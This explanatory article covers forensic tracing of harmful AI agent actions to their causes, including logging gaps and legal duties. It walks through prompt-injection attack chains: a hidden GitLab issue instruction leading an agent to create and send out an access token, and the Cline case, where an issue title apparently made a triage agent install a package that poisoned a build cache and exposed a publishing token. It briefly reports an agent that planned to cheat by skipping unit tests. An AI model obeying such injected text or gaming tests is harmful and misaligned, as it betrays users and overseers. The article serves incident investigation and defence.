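# How investigators trace an AI agent's harmful action back to its cause

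## What has to be reconstructed when an agent does harm

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. People use agents to write software, answer email, search the web and run commands on computers. When an agent does harm, such as deleting data or sending a password to a stranger, the harmful act often comes after many other steps, and the user may not have asked for anything like it. Investigators work backward from the act to its cause, which may be the user's request, a web page, a tool's output, a message from another agent or the system's configuration.

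An investigation has to answer three questions: what the agent did, what caused it to do that, and how well the evidence supports the answer. It helps to keep these separate because a complete list of an agent's actions can show what it did without showing the cause.

Methods for tracing an AI agent's harmful action to its cause are new. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) noted that the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for a root cause analysis after serious incidents, but the EU had not yet described how to conduct one.

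### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. It cannot open a page or send an email by itself, so a second piece of software, the harness, does this for it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it produces a step. In Codex this includes general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a message about file and network permissions, any standing instructions from configuration files, a note on the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.
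2. The model writes a step. This is either a message to the user or a tool call, meaning a request that the harness do something, such as run a command.
3. The harness carries out the tool call.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the context and queries the model again.

The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for a single request before then.

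Each new context normally begins with the whole of the old one, word for word, so a sentence from the third tool result can still affect what the model writes at its ninetieth step. The exception is compaction, in which the harness replaces a context that has grown too long with a shorter summary. A passage may be missing from that summary but still have influenced what it says.

Text from outside enters the same context as the user's request. Codex labels messages with roles that indicate how much weight the model should give them, but a model can still follow an instruction it reads on a web page. Security researchers call it prompt injection when somebody places such an instruction in material the agent will read and the agent follows it. Any earlier text in the context could therefore have caused a harmful tool call.

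### An example: the GitLab issue

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes a security test built around an isolated copy of GitLab, a website where software developers store code and discuss faults in threads called issues. A user gives the agent a harmless task, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. The attacker can open issues and post comments but controls nothing else on the site. One of the attacker's twelve goals on GitLab is to make the agent create an access token, which lets its holder into an account much as a password does, and send it to an outside address.

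*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) divides a nearly identical attack into seven steps. The agent reads the issue, encounters the hidden instruction, goes to the settings, opens the tokens page, creates a token, builds a web request containing it, and sends the request to the attacker.

Each of these actions is unremarkable on its own. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) notes that a user may have an innocent reason for wanting a token placed in a web address, such as connecting the project to an outside management tool. An investigator who knows only that the agent created a token and sent it elsewhere cannot tell whether the token was stolen or sent at the user's request.

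*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes a publicly documented attack that resembles the example but took place outside the laboratory copy, on GitHub, a similar site. A user asked an agent to deal with an issue, and text in the issue led the agent to fetch information from private repositories and publish it in a public one.

### The chain as a graph

Investigators can draw an agent's run as a graph, with a node for each input and step and an arrow wherever one depends on another. A complete log shows some of these arrows directly, and the investigator has to infer the rest.

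| From | To | Status | Ground for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Agent opens the issue | Inferred | The request names the issue, and the action fits it |
| Call to open the issue | Page text, with the hidden instruction | Recorded | Call and result carry the same identifier |
| Hidden instruction | Agent opens the settings and the tokens page | Inferred | The instruction asks for a token; the user's request does not |
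| Call to create a token | Token | Recorded | Call and result carry the same identifier |
| Token | Web request to the outside address | Reuse recorded, reason inferred | The same string of characters stands in both |
| Hidden instruction | Web request to the outside address | Reuse recorded, reason inferred | The address stands in the instruction and nowhere else in the earlier context |

The recorded links pass through the harness, which returns a result in response to the model's call. *Tokengeist* (2026), a method for tracing sources through long conversations, gives the link between a tool result and its call a fixed score of 1.0 and calculates scores only for links that pass through text the model wrote.

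Matching strings are intermediate evidence. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links an earlier output to a later call only if a web address, file path, file name, identifier or hash matches uniquely. It treats the match as a record of reused text and doesn't claim that the output caused the call. In the GitLab example, the match is strong evidence of where the token came from, since GitLab generated it during the run, but investigators still have to infer why the agent sent it.

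An investigator also has to follow every branch of the graph back to text that came from outside the agent. Suppose that the agent, after reading the issue, wrote itself a plan to create a token first and add the thumbs-up afterwards. Someone who looks only one step back from the harmful act finds the agent's own plan and no attacker. *Tokengeist* calls this "provenance collapse", where the outside source gets little credit because an intermediate step has already restated it.

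*AgentTrace* (2026) automates a backward search of this kind, starting from the visible error. It ranked the root cause first in 90 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the field of work. But the failures were synthetic, and investigators of a real incident have no known answer to check the ranking against.

### Order in time and causation

A reliable log gives the order of events, which lets investigators rule out some causes. Text that entered the context after the agent created the token cannot have caused that action. But investigators cannot tell from the order alone which of the many earlier events was the cause.

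Suppose the agent read the issue, then the project's style guide, and then opened the settings. The last thing it read before leaving its task was the style guide, which contains nothing about tokens. *CockpitHAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures among cooperating agents, measures the distance between two steps by dependence rather than by order. Two steps are close if the later one mentions something the earlier one introduced, carries out its plan, uses its tool output or follows its instructions. By this measure, the issue can be a direct neighbour of the final web request even if fifty steps lie between them.

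Such signs are not proof. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes evidence that was available to an agent from evidence the agent used. Everything in the context was available, so to show that a passage made a difference, an investigator has to ask what would have happened without it.

### The but-for test

An input is a but-for cause of an action if the action would not have happened had that input been absent and everything else stayed the same.

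*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* describes CausalTrace, a system that builds a causal model from the record of a run. Arrows in the model show where data or trust was passed, or where one step made another possible. CausalTrace then computes whether the harmful outcome would still have occurred if the injection had been blocked.

An investigator with access to the same model and harness can instead run an experiment: restore the context as it stood just before the agent opened the settings, delete the hidden instruction and let the agent continue. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a single rerun proves little. The useful quantity is a difference between two frequencies, where A is the action and p the passage under test:

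effect of p = P(A | context with p) − P(A | context without p)

Suppose the agent creates a token in 30 of 100 reruns with the instruction and in none of 100 without it. The instruction then very probably made the difference in the original run too, even though it led to a token in only 30 percent of reruns. If the agent instead creates a token in 20 of the 100 reruns without the instruction, then the instruction accounts for only about a third of the tokens created with it (10 of 30), assuming that it never prevents one. Investigators cannot tell from those reruns whether the instruction caused the original token. The comparison also requires the original model version and settings, which an operator may no longer have.

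The test fails when there are duplicate causes. Suppose the attacker put the same instruction in the issue and in a comment below it, and either would have been enough:

| Instruction in the issue | Instruction in the comment | Agent creates a token |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Yes |
| Deleted | Present | Yes |
| Present | Deleted | Yes |
| Deleted | Deleted | No |

If either of two passages in an agent's context was enough to make it commit a theft, an investigator who deletes one passage at a time will conclude that neither caused it. The investigator can instead delete both, then restore each alone to see whether the theft recurs. This requires some prior suspicion about which passages to test together, because *n* passages have 2ⁿ combinations and a long context may hold thousands of passages, too many to test every combination.

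A reserve cause produces a similar error. If the second copy of the instruction was on a page the agent would have opened later, a rerun without the first copy would reach the second and end in the same theft. Investigators can correct this error using the log, which shows that the second copy was not yet in the context when the agent acted and so did not cause the original theft.

### Trigger and enabling conditions

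The but-for test is also too broad. Without the user's request for a thumbs-up, the agent would never have opened the issue, so that request counts as a cause of the theft. So does the account's ability to create tokens.

Investigators therefore need to separate the trigger from the enabling conditions. The trigger is the input that led the agent to act harmfully, in this case the hidden instruction. The enabling conditions allowed that input to cause harm: an account with broad permissions, a harness that did not ask for approval before the agent created a token, and an open connection to outside addresses. The operator, the organisation or person that runs the agent, can rarely stop strangers from writing hostile text, but it can change these conditions.

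Agents often have permissions that go well beyond their task. *ceLLMate* (2025), a system for confining browser agents, found that an agent needs only two permissions, reading issues and writing issues, to comment on a GitLab issue or upvote it. An agent that does this with the full rights of its user's account can do much more than the task requires.

Tests confirm that a trigger alone is not enough to cause harm. In experiments by Evtimov and colleagues, agents began to follow the injected instruction in 16 to 86 percent of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0 to 17 percent. The researchers attributed the gap to the limited ability of 2025 agents and warned that more capable ones might be more vulnerable without better protection. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) later measured how often the same test diverted a basic agent from its task, whether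 or not the attacker succeeded. On GitLab, it did so in 14.6 to 29.2 percent of cases, depending on the model. An investigator should likewise establish separately why the agent left its task and why nothing stopped it afterwards.

### Where the evidence lies

Three parties may hold records of the GitLab theft. The operator has the trace, which is the ordered record of inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results. It can show what the agent read before it acted. The model provider may be able to read material that the operator cannot. The counterparty is an outside party whose systems the agent used or affected. It can show what reached those systems, when, and under whose account.

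Investigators sometimes need two parties to cooperate before they can read a single record. Codex, for example, receives the model's reasoning as a summary and an encrypted version. Bolin explains that for customers who have opted out of data storage, OpenAI keeps the decryption key but not the data. Investigators can then recover the full reasoning only if the operator has saved the encrypted text and OpenAI agrees to decrypt it.

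GitLab, the counterparty here, keeps fairly detailed records. According to its *Audit event schema and examples*, an entry can include the account, the time, the IP address and the object affected. *Audit event types* lists the creation of access tokens and deploy tokens, though saved entries are available only on the paid Premium and Ultimate tiers. If an agent acts for a person through its own service account, the entry can include both. If it uses the person's ordinary login, the entry would presumably look as if that person had created the token. *Personal access tokens* describes a page that shows the dates of a token's use and the last five distinct IP addresses that connected with it. An unfamiliar address there would suggest that somebody used the stolen token, but it would not explain why the agent gave the token away.

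### Three kinds of causal factor

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for sorting possible causes and list the records developers should keep. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where analysts follow a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake.

| Factor | Meaning | In the GitLab example |
|---|---|---|
| System | Choices in training and design that stay the same from one use to the next | Training that left the model prone to obey commands in web pages; a harness that does not filter them |
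| Contextual | Conditions of the particular task, its tools and its information | The hidden instruction; the permission to create tokens |
| Cognitive | Visible flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts | The agent treats text on the page as part of its task |

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" as a label for behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

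Both the hidden instruction and the excessive permission are contextual factors in the framework, although they played different parts in the theft, so investigators still need to distinguish triggers from enabling conditions. Ezell and colleagues accept that system and contextual factors overlap, and they advise analysts to use whichever category points to a remedy. The framework is best used to generate hypotheses, which the investigator then tests against the records.

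Ezell and colleagues used public information to study EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the office assistant reveal private data. They could identify the malicious email as a contextual factor and the failure to filter it as a system factor, but they could not determine the cognitive error. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden command for a request from the user, or it may have identified the command as malicious and complied anyway. The same uncertainty applies to the GitLab theft, because either error would produce similar tool calls. A reasoning trace, the text a model writes for itself before it acts, might help distinguish between the two, but the researchers caution that this text does not always match the process that produced the action.

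## What agent logs usually record and what they leave out

The graph of the GitLab theft assumed a complete log. A real log may record when an agent called a tool but not what the agent had read beforehand.

### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues ask developers and deployers to keep three groups of records:

- **Activity logs:** the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the user's prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and the inputs and outputs of other components such as filters. Each entry also needs a time and identifiers for the user, the session and the component.
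- **System documentation and access:** the exact model version, settings such as temperature (which controls how random the model's choice of words is), and a log of changes to the system. After a severe incident, investigators may also need access to the system itself.
- **Tool information:** the tool's version, the agent's calls and their results, any errors, how the agent gained access, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

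These records help identify different causes. The text of a web page can reveal a contextual factor, such as a hidden instruction, and a change log can reveal a system factor. Reasoning, actions and log metadata can help identify all three kinds of factor in the framework.

Ezell and colleagues don't expect everyone who reports an incident to publish all of this. Reports can omit or redact personal data, but developers should store complete inputs and outputs by default so that investigators can request them later. Users also hold some of the records, such as the permissions they gave the agent and their browser settings.

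### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for software monitoring data. Its *Inside the LLM Call* lists three coding agents that can already export data in these formats: VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code.

The basic unit is a span, an entry for one operation with its start time, end time and a link to the operation that started it. An agent's run produces a tree of spans, with the run at the top and a span beneath it for each model query and tool call.

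OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define the fields. They give each field a requirement level:

| Level | Main fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Kind of operation; for an agent's run, also the model provider |
| Required under certain conditions | Requested model; agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; type of error if the operation failed |
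| Recommended | Model that answered; temperature; number of tokens (pieces of words) read and written; tool's name; tool call identifier |
| Opt-in | System prompt; messages to and from the model; tool definitions; tool call arguments and results; search queries and retrieved documents |

Agent logs leave out nearly everything an investigator would need to find a cause unless an operator turns on the opt-in fields. OpenTelemetry recommends that software not capture instructions, messages or outputs by default, because they are often large and may contain sensitive data. In VS Code Copilot, for example, the default data includes model names, token counts and durations, but prompts and tool arguments are recorded only if a single setting is turned on.

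For production systems that handle sensitive or very large content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the span. This would help investigators because the operator could restrict access to the text without discarding it. But OpenTelemetry's conventions still listed a common way of writing those references as unfinished work.

These rules may change. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, according to its *Generative AI semantic conventions*. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on a software vendor's blog, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August.

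### Missing text

The most serious omission is the model's full context when the agent decided to act. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists this context as evidence that exists only briefly and that systems rarely save. Without it, investigators cannot confirm that the hidden instruction was in the model's context when the agent opened GitLab's settings, and they cannot restore that context for a but-for test.

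Saved messages may not be enough to reconstruct the model's full input. OpenTelemetry's format preserves the order of the messages but puts tool definitions, and often the system prompt, in separate fields. An investigator who has only the messages could miss an instruction in a tool's description.

Retrieved text can also change after the agent reads it. If the attacker edits the GitLab issue an hour after the theft, the log still contains the issue's address, but an investigator who opens it finds nothing suspicious and can't link the page to the instruction in the agent's context. Switching on the field for retrieved documents may not help, because OpenTelemetry specifies only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. For this reason, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend taking snapshots of retrieval stores, the document collections that an agent searches.

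If a compaction summary repeats an instruction from an outside passage without naming the source, it breaks the link between that passage and the agent's later steps. The agent conventions published before the move have no field for recording that compaction happened.

Without compaction, the number of input tokens should rise from one model query to the next. If it falls from 180,000 to 25,000 in the middle of a run, the harness has probably compacted or cut the context, but investigators can't tell from the count which text the harness removed.

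Truncated text can mislead an investigator in two ways. OpenTelemetry allows software to shorten messages in the log, so the model may have read an instruction that the log does not contain. A harness may also pass the model only part of a tool's output, so the tool's log contains text that the model never read. Ezell and colleagues describe a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not receive all the error messages from the terminal. An investigator with the full terminal output might wrongly conclude that the agent ignored the messages it never received.

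### Missing versions

Investigators need to know which model, system prompt and tools were in use, both to rerun the agent and to check whether a recent change caused the harm. A model's ordinary name may not identify the exact version. In OpenTelemetry's examples, software requests `gpt-4` and receives an answer from `gpt-4-0613`. OpenTelemetry recommends, but does not require, recording which model answered, and an April 2026 edition of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* no longer lists that field for agents that run on a remote service.

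Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may update a model without telling its customers, so a later rerun could test a different system. They describe reliably proving which version produced an answer, called model-version attestation, as an unsolved problem. A tool's version can also be hard to establish, because OpenTelemetry's tool call record has fields for the tool's name and description but none for its version.

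If the logs leave out the system prompt, investigators may be unable to find the cause. Ezell and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after its developer, xAI, modified the system prompt. An investigator who had only the users' messages would have found nothing in them to explain this.

Even a developer with a full change log may struggle to identify the cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suggested that several changes had contributed together, although each had looked beneficial by itself. The harm may have required a combination of changes, unlike in the GitLab example, where either of the duplicate instructions was enough.

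### Missing reasoning

A provider may withhold a model's reasoning, or supply it only in summary or encrypted form, as with Codex. Investigators then lose possible evidence connecting what the model read to what it did next.

A summary can be accurate and still omit the detail that matters. Suppose the model writes that the issue contains an instruction to create a token and that it will treat this as part of the user's task. The summary "the agent prepares an access token" describes the next action but omits where the instruction came from and the agent's mistake in attributing it to the user.

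Ezell and colleagues report that, during an evaluation, an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping unit tests, which are checks on small parts of a program. The tool calls alone would have shown that the agent skipped the tests, but not that it had planned to cheat. Public incident databases seldom include an agent's reasoning, because reporting is voluntary and the reasoning may be sensitive.

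### Missing identities and times

An agent may hand part of its task to a sub-agent, a second agent that works under it. If the sub-agent causes harm, investigators need an identifier that connects its run to the parent's message. Otherwise they may see a harmful tool call in one log and an ordinary request in another, with no proof that the two are connected. OpenTelemetry's tree of spans can provide the link, but another company may run the sub-agent and keep its logs separately.

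*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent logs, found that existing methods record an agent's local activity extensively but capture interactions between agents less consistently. Most of these methods build logging into the software that runs the agent. Few also use outside observation, which could help confirm that a message reached its destination.

The time of each action matters when investigators compare the operator's log with another party's. Suppose GitLab recorded the creation of a token at 14:03:12. If the operator's log gives only the start and end of the agent's run, 13:40 and 14:20, investigators can't tell from these times whether the token was created by the agent or by the user, who was logged in throughout. A timestamp for each tool call would help, provided the two clocks agree or investigators know the difference between them.

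Shared credentials make the problem worse, because the outside service's records may not distinguish the agent from the person whose login it uses. OpenTelemetry's conventions have no field for the account the agent used, in either agent records or tool call records. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to record whether the credentials came from the user or the developer, or whether the agent created its own account. They also note that browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

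### Possible substitutes

Investigators can sometimes fill these gaps from other records, although most substitutes provide weaker evidence:

| Missing record | Broken causal link | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | From an input to the agent's decision | Rebuild it from saved messages, tool results and the harness's code |
| Retrieved text as it stood | From an outside page to the context | The site's edit history, a web archive or a cached copy |
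| Model, prompt and tool versions | From a change in the system to the action | Release notes, the operator's code history or the provider's records |
| Text lost to compaction or truncation | From an early passage to a later step | Original tool results or files left on the machine |
| Parent and sub-agent identifiers | From a handoff to the sub-agent's action | Identical text in both logs, supported by close times |
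| Times of individual actions | From a tool call to its outside effect | The counterparty's timestamps |
| Full reasoning | From what the model read to why it acted | The provider's copy, a summary or repeated reruns |
| Separate credentials | From the agent to an action under a person's name | IP addresses, device records and matching tool calls |

Whether a substitute is available depends on who is investigating. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its prompts, tool calls and retrieved documents, but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether someone tampered with the training data. A regulator may have only the assistant's inputs and outputs, and has to ask the other two for the rest. Providers do not yet have a standard procedure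 for disclosing such evidence.

### One log entry, written twice

The step at which the GitLab agent creates a token shows how much the choice of fields matters. With OpenTelemetry's opt-in fields switched off, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Operation | Execute tool |
| Tool | Create access token |
| Call identifier | call_06 |
| Start and end | 14:03:11 to 14:03:12 |
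| Error | None |

The log entry records that the agent called the tool and that the call succeeded, but not what the token allowed, which account the agent used or why it requested a token.

A more useful entry would add the following fields. A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a text, and altering the text almost certainly changes the code.

| Added field | Value | What an investigator can do with it |
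|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Full access to the project; no expiry date | Assess how much access the agent gave away |
| Result | Fingerprint of the token | Match the token to the later web request without a usable copy |
| Context | Reference to a saved copy of everything sent to the model | Look for possible causes and rerun the step |
| Sources | Issue page fetched at 14:02:40, with its text | Find the hidden instruction even if the attacker later deletes it |
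| Compaction | None so far | Rule out text lost to an earlier summary |
| Versions | Exact model version; fingerprints of the system prompt and tool definitions | Check that a rerun uses the same system |
| Reasoning | Summary, with the encrypted text saved | Form a hypothesis and ask the provider for the full text |
| Parent agent | None | Rule out a handoff from another agent |
| Account | User's login, from the operator's server | Match the call to GitLab's audit entry |
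| Approval | Not requested | Identify a missing safeguard |

With the second entry, an investigator can find the instruction in the saved context and confirm that the user did not ask for a token. The investigator must still infer the cause, but can test that inference by rerunning the agent without the instruction. The fingerprint also keeps working tokens out of the log, where an attacker could steal them.

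*AgentTrace*, a proposed logging format (not the search method of the same name), similarly records an agent's operations together with its reasoning and surroundings. Its developers present it as an open standard, but the proposal is not evidence that operators have adopted it.

### What operators keep in practice

Default settings determine what a log contains unless an operator changes them, but they do not show how many operators do. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* does not show this either, because it compares methods from research and does not measure what companies store.

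Operators may also discard records. OpenTelemetry supports sampling, which keeps only some spans to reduce the volume of data, so a harmful tool call may leave no entry. Companies also delete records after a set period. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. If a victim discovered a theft after six weeks and Anthropic had not detected a breach, its copy could already be gone. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored no data by default.

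Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's account. This would preserve evidence of harm that is discovered late, but would also require storing more personal data.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires some logging, but the events it specifies would not be enough to trace a cause. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must help people identify risks or substantial changes, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control, generally for at least six months. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page lists the logging requirement as applying from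 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as machinery. The act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of use, the database searched, the data that matched and who verified the result. It does not expressly require other systems to save the full context, retrieved text or reasoning. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs with inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions fall short when people and AI share high-risk work, because many failures arise from unclear delegation or poor oversight. The GitLab agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator could keep only the bare entry without breaching these articles.

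## The Cline package compromise: following an injected instruction to its effects

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with a command-line version distributed through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February 2026, an intruder published version 2.3.0 on npm, which also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's machine. Many reports attributed the release to an instruction in the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI agent working for Cline had supposedly read and obeyed three weeks earlier.

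Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, had described how such an attack could work eight days before the release. Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, gives Cline's own account. Both describe the same route:

1. In December 2025 Cline set up an agent, running Anthropic's Claude Code, to read and sort new issues on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands.
2. An instruction in an issue's title leads the agent to install a package, and the package runs the attacker's code.
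3. That code replaces files in a cache, a store that Cline's automated jobs share.
4. Cline's nightly release job loads the altered files, which lets the attacker copy the token that Cline uses to publish on npm.
5. The attacker publishes a package with the token. A token from the nightly job is enough, because Cline publishes its nightly and ordinary versions as the same npm package.

Working backward from the release, the evidence is strong at both ends of this chain and weak in the middle:

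| Link, from effect to cause | Record | Who held it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to npm token | The package; Cline's statement about the token | npm and Cline | Proves the contents; the token rests on Cline's word |
| Token to nightly release job | Unusual failures from 31 January to 3 February | GitHub, in public | Fits theft; points to tampering |
| Altered cache to the agent's job | None published | Possibly GitHub | Inferred |
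| Agent's command to issue title | None published from the original run; Khan's tests | Possibly Cline or Anthropic | Inferred, with support from the tests |
| Issue title to its author | Copy of the title, account name and time | GH Archive, an outside archive | Proves that the account posted the instruction |

### The release

Cline compared version 2.3.0 with the previous release, 2.2.3. The main program file had the same fingerprint in both, and only the file describing the package differed. The intruder had raised the version number in that file and added a command to install OpenClaw.

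This comparison shows what the release contained, but people disagreed about how serious it was. Rizwan writes that no user received malicious code, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, classifies the release as malicious. BeyondMachines points out that OpenClaw sets up a permanent background service with broad access to the machine.

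The intruder published the package at 11:26 UTC. Cline released a clean version at 19:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 19:30, so the exposure lasted about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) makes the stronger claim of "4,000 installations". Build servers and mirrors also download packages, sometimes repeatedly, so the number of affected developers could be much lower. Briefly also reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is independent evidence that the added command ran on some machines.

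### The token and the failed revocation

Rizwan writes that the intruder published the package with an npm token that Cline had exposed and then failed to revoke. Cline has not published the record that identifies the token, but it had little reason to falsely blame itself.

Version 2.3.0 lacked a provenance attestation, a signed statement of which build produced a package. BeyondMachines reports that legitimate versions had one, which is further evidence that the release did not come from Cline's normal process. However, Rizwan writes that versions from 2.4.0 onward "now include" attestations. If earlier legitimate versions also had none, the missing attestation is very weak evidence.

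Khan had reported the flaw privately on 1 January and tried to reach Cline again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February. He published his findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes Cline removed the agent and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Cline then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not display the exposed one.

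The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a marketplace that carries Cline's editor extension. He forwarded the information to Cline, which told him on 11 February that it had revoked all its earlier publishing tokens. On 17 February, after the release, Cline sent him a correction. Rizwan describes the mistaken deletion but mentions neither the email nor the false assurance. An investigator with only Cline's account would not know that Cline had received a warning a week before the release.

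The failed revocation was an enabling condition, and it passes the but-for test more clearly than anything else in the case. If Cline had revoked the right token on 9 February, nobody could have used it to publish on 17 February, however they had obtained it. But removing the agent in early January would have prevented the release only if the intruder stole the token through the agent.

### Signs of tampering in the nightly builds

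After reporting the flaw, Khan kept checking the public results of Cline's automated jobs and found strange failures in the nightly releases between 31 January and 3 February. A clean-up step that rarely fails had stopped without producing any output. One job had also loaded a cache that seemed to lack the expected files. Khan recognised the silent failure as a sign of Cacheract, a tool he had published to demonstrate this kind of cache tampering.

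These failures are good evidence that somebody altered the cache before Khan's disclosure, but weaker evidence that somebody stole the token. Khan explains that the silent failure occurs when the tool's altered file is malformed or unsuited to the machine, which means part of the tampering malfunctioned in that run. A run in which the intruder copied the token without difficulty might look normal.

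The failures also do not show which job put the altered files in the cache. Khan called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious path but wrote that the first point of entry was unclear.

### The issue of 28 January

Cline's post-mortem does not identify any particular issue as the source of the attack. Michael Bargury found a candidate in GH Archive, which stores copies of public events on GitHub. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, and his working record, *Claude Code transcript* (2026), give this sequence for 28 January:

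| Time (UTC) | Action by the account glthub-actions | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 03:39:00 | Copies Cline's repository | GH Archive |
| 03:41:00 | Alters the copy so that installing it fetches and runs a script | Saved change on GitHub |
| 03:51:19 | Opens issue 8904, whose title gives an instruction to install the altered copy | GH Archive |
| 03:56 | Closes the issue and renames it "user error" | GH Archive |

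GitHub shows title changes in an issue's public timeline, so the original title was still visible there after the account renamed the issue. The issue and its timeline were later deleted, so Bargury had to recover the original title from GH Archive.

The altered package also survived, because GitHub keeps changes made in a copied repository after the copy is gone. The account had made the change through GitHub's website, and GitHub signed it, so its recorded time does not depend on a clock the attacker controlled. The issue's title included the change's identifier, so the link between the issue and the altered package is very strong.

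Investigators do not have the script that the package was meant to fetch. The account had stored it in a separate GitHub service for short files, and the files are gone. GH Archive does not cover that service, and Bargury found no copy in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. Investigators can therefore show that the package would have run a script from that address, but not that the script tampered with the cache.

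The date of the issue shows that somebody tried to exploit the flaw twelve days before Khan disclosed it. Cline removed the agent on 9 February, so if the intruder stole the token through the agent, the theft happened before that date and only the publication came after it. Some early accounts give a different order of events. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes an intruder exploiting the flaw eight days after the disclosure.

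The attacker may have learned the method from Khan's tests. Khan confirmed that his test repository had been public, and it contained similar instructions from 2 January. Bargury's working record lists this explanation with medium confidence, based on the timing and the similar technique.

After its first attempt, the account opened and closed more issues until 31 January and repeatedly changed which version of the script its package would fetch. The first attempt may have failed, or the attacker may have been developing the later stages.

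Both possibilities are hard to reconcile with Bargury's statement that the account compromised Cline's credentials at 10:51 pm Eastern time on 27 January. That is 03:51 UTC on 28 January, the same minute the account opened the issue. On the route Khan described, the attacker would have had to wait about 22 hours for the next nightly release, at about 02:00 UTC.

### What the agent did with the title

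Neither Cline nor Bargury has published a log showing how the agent responded to issue 8904. But Cline had set the agent to start whenever somebody opened an issue and had put the issue's title directly in its prompt, so the agent very probably ran with the injected instruction in its context.

Khan's tests are the best evidence of what happened next. He mirrored Cline's repository, changed the workflow only to turn on debug logging, and put a similar instruction in an issue title. The agent installed the package in every attempt. Khan does not give the number of attempts or report comparison runs without the instruction. Still, without it, an agent sorting issues would have had no evident reason to install a package from that address.

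The tests make it likely that Cline's agent also followed the injected instruction on 28 January, but they reproduced only the first step. Khan worked out the rest of the route from Cline's settings and his experience using the same cache technique elsewhere. He showed that an attacker could run commands through the agent and gave good reasons to think this could lead to the token, but did not establish that this intruder had followed the route to the end.

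A log of the original run might show whether the agent obeyed the injected instruction. According to the blog post *Lab Notes* (2026), Claude Code writes a complete transcript of every run to disk. But Cline's agent ran on a temporary machine, so the transcript would have disappeared with it unless Cline had saved a copy elsewhere, and Rizwan does not mention one.

Even a complete transcript would not show everything the package's script did. It would show the agent's install command and the output that came back, but the script would start automatically during installation, without the model seeing its contents first. To learn what the script did, an investigator would need records of the programs that ran on the machine and the connections they made.

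### Other routes to the token

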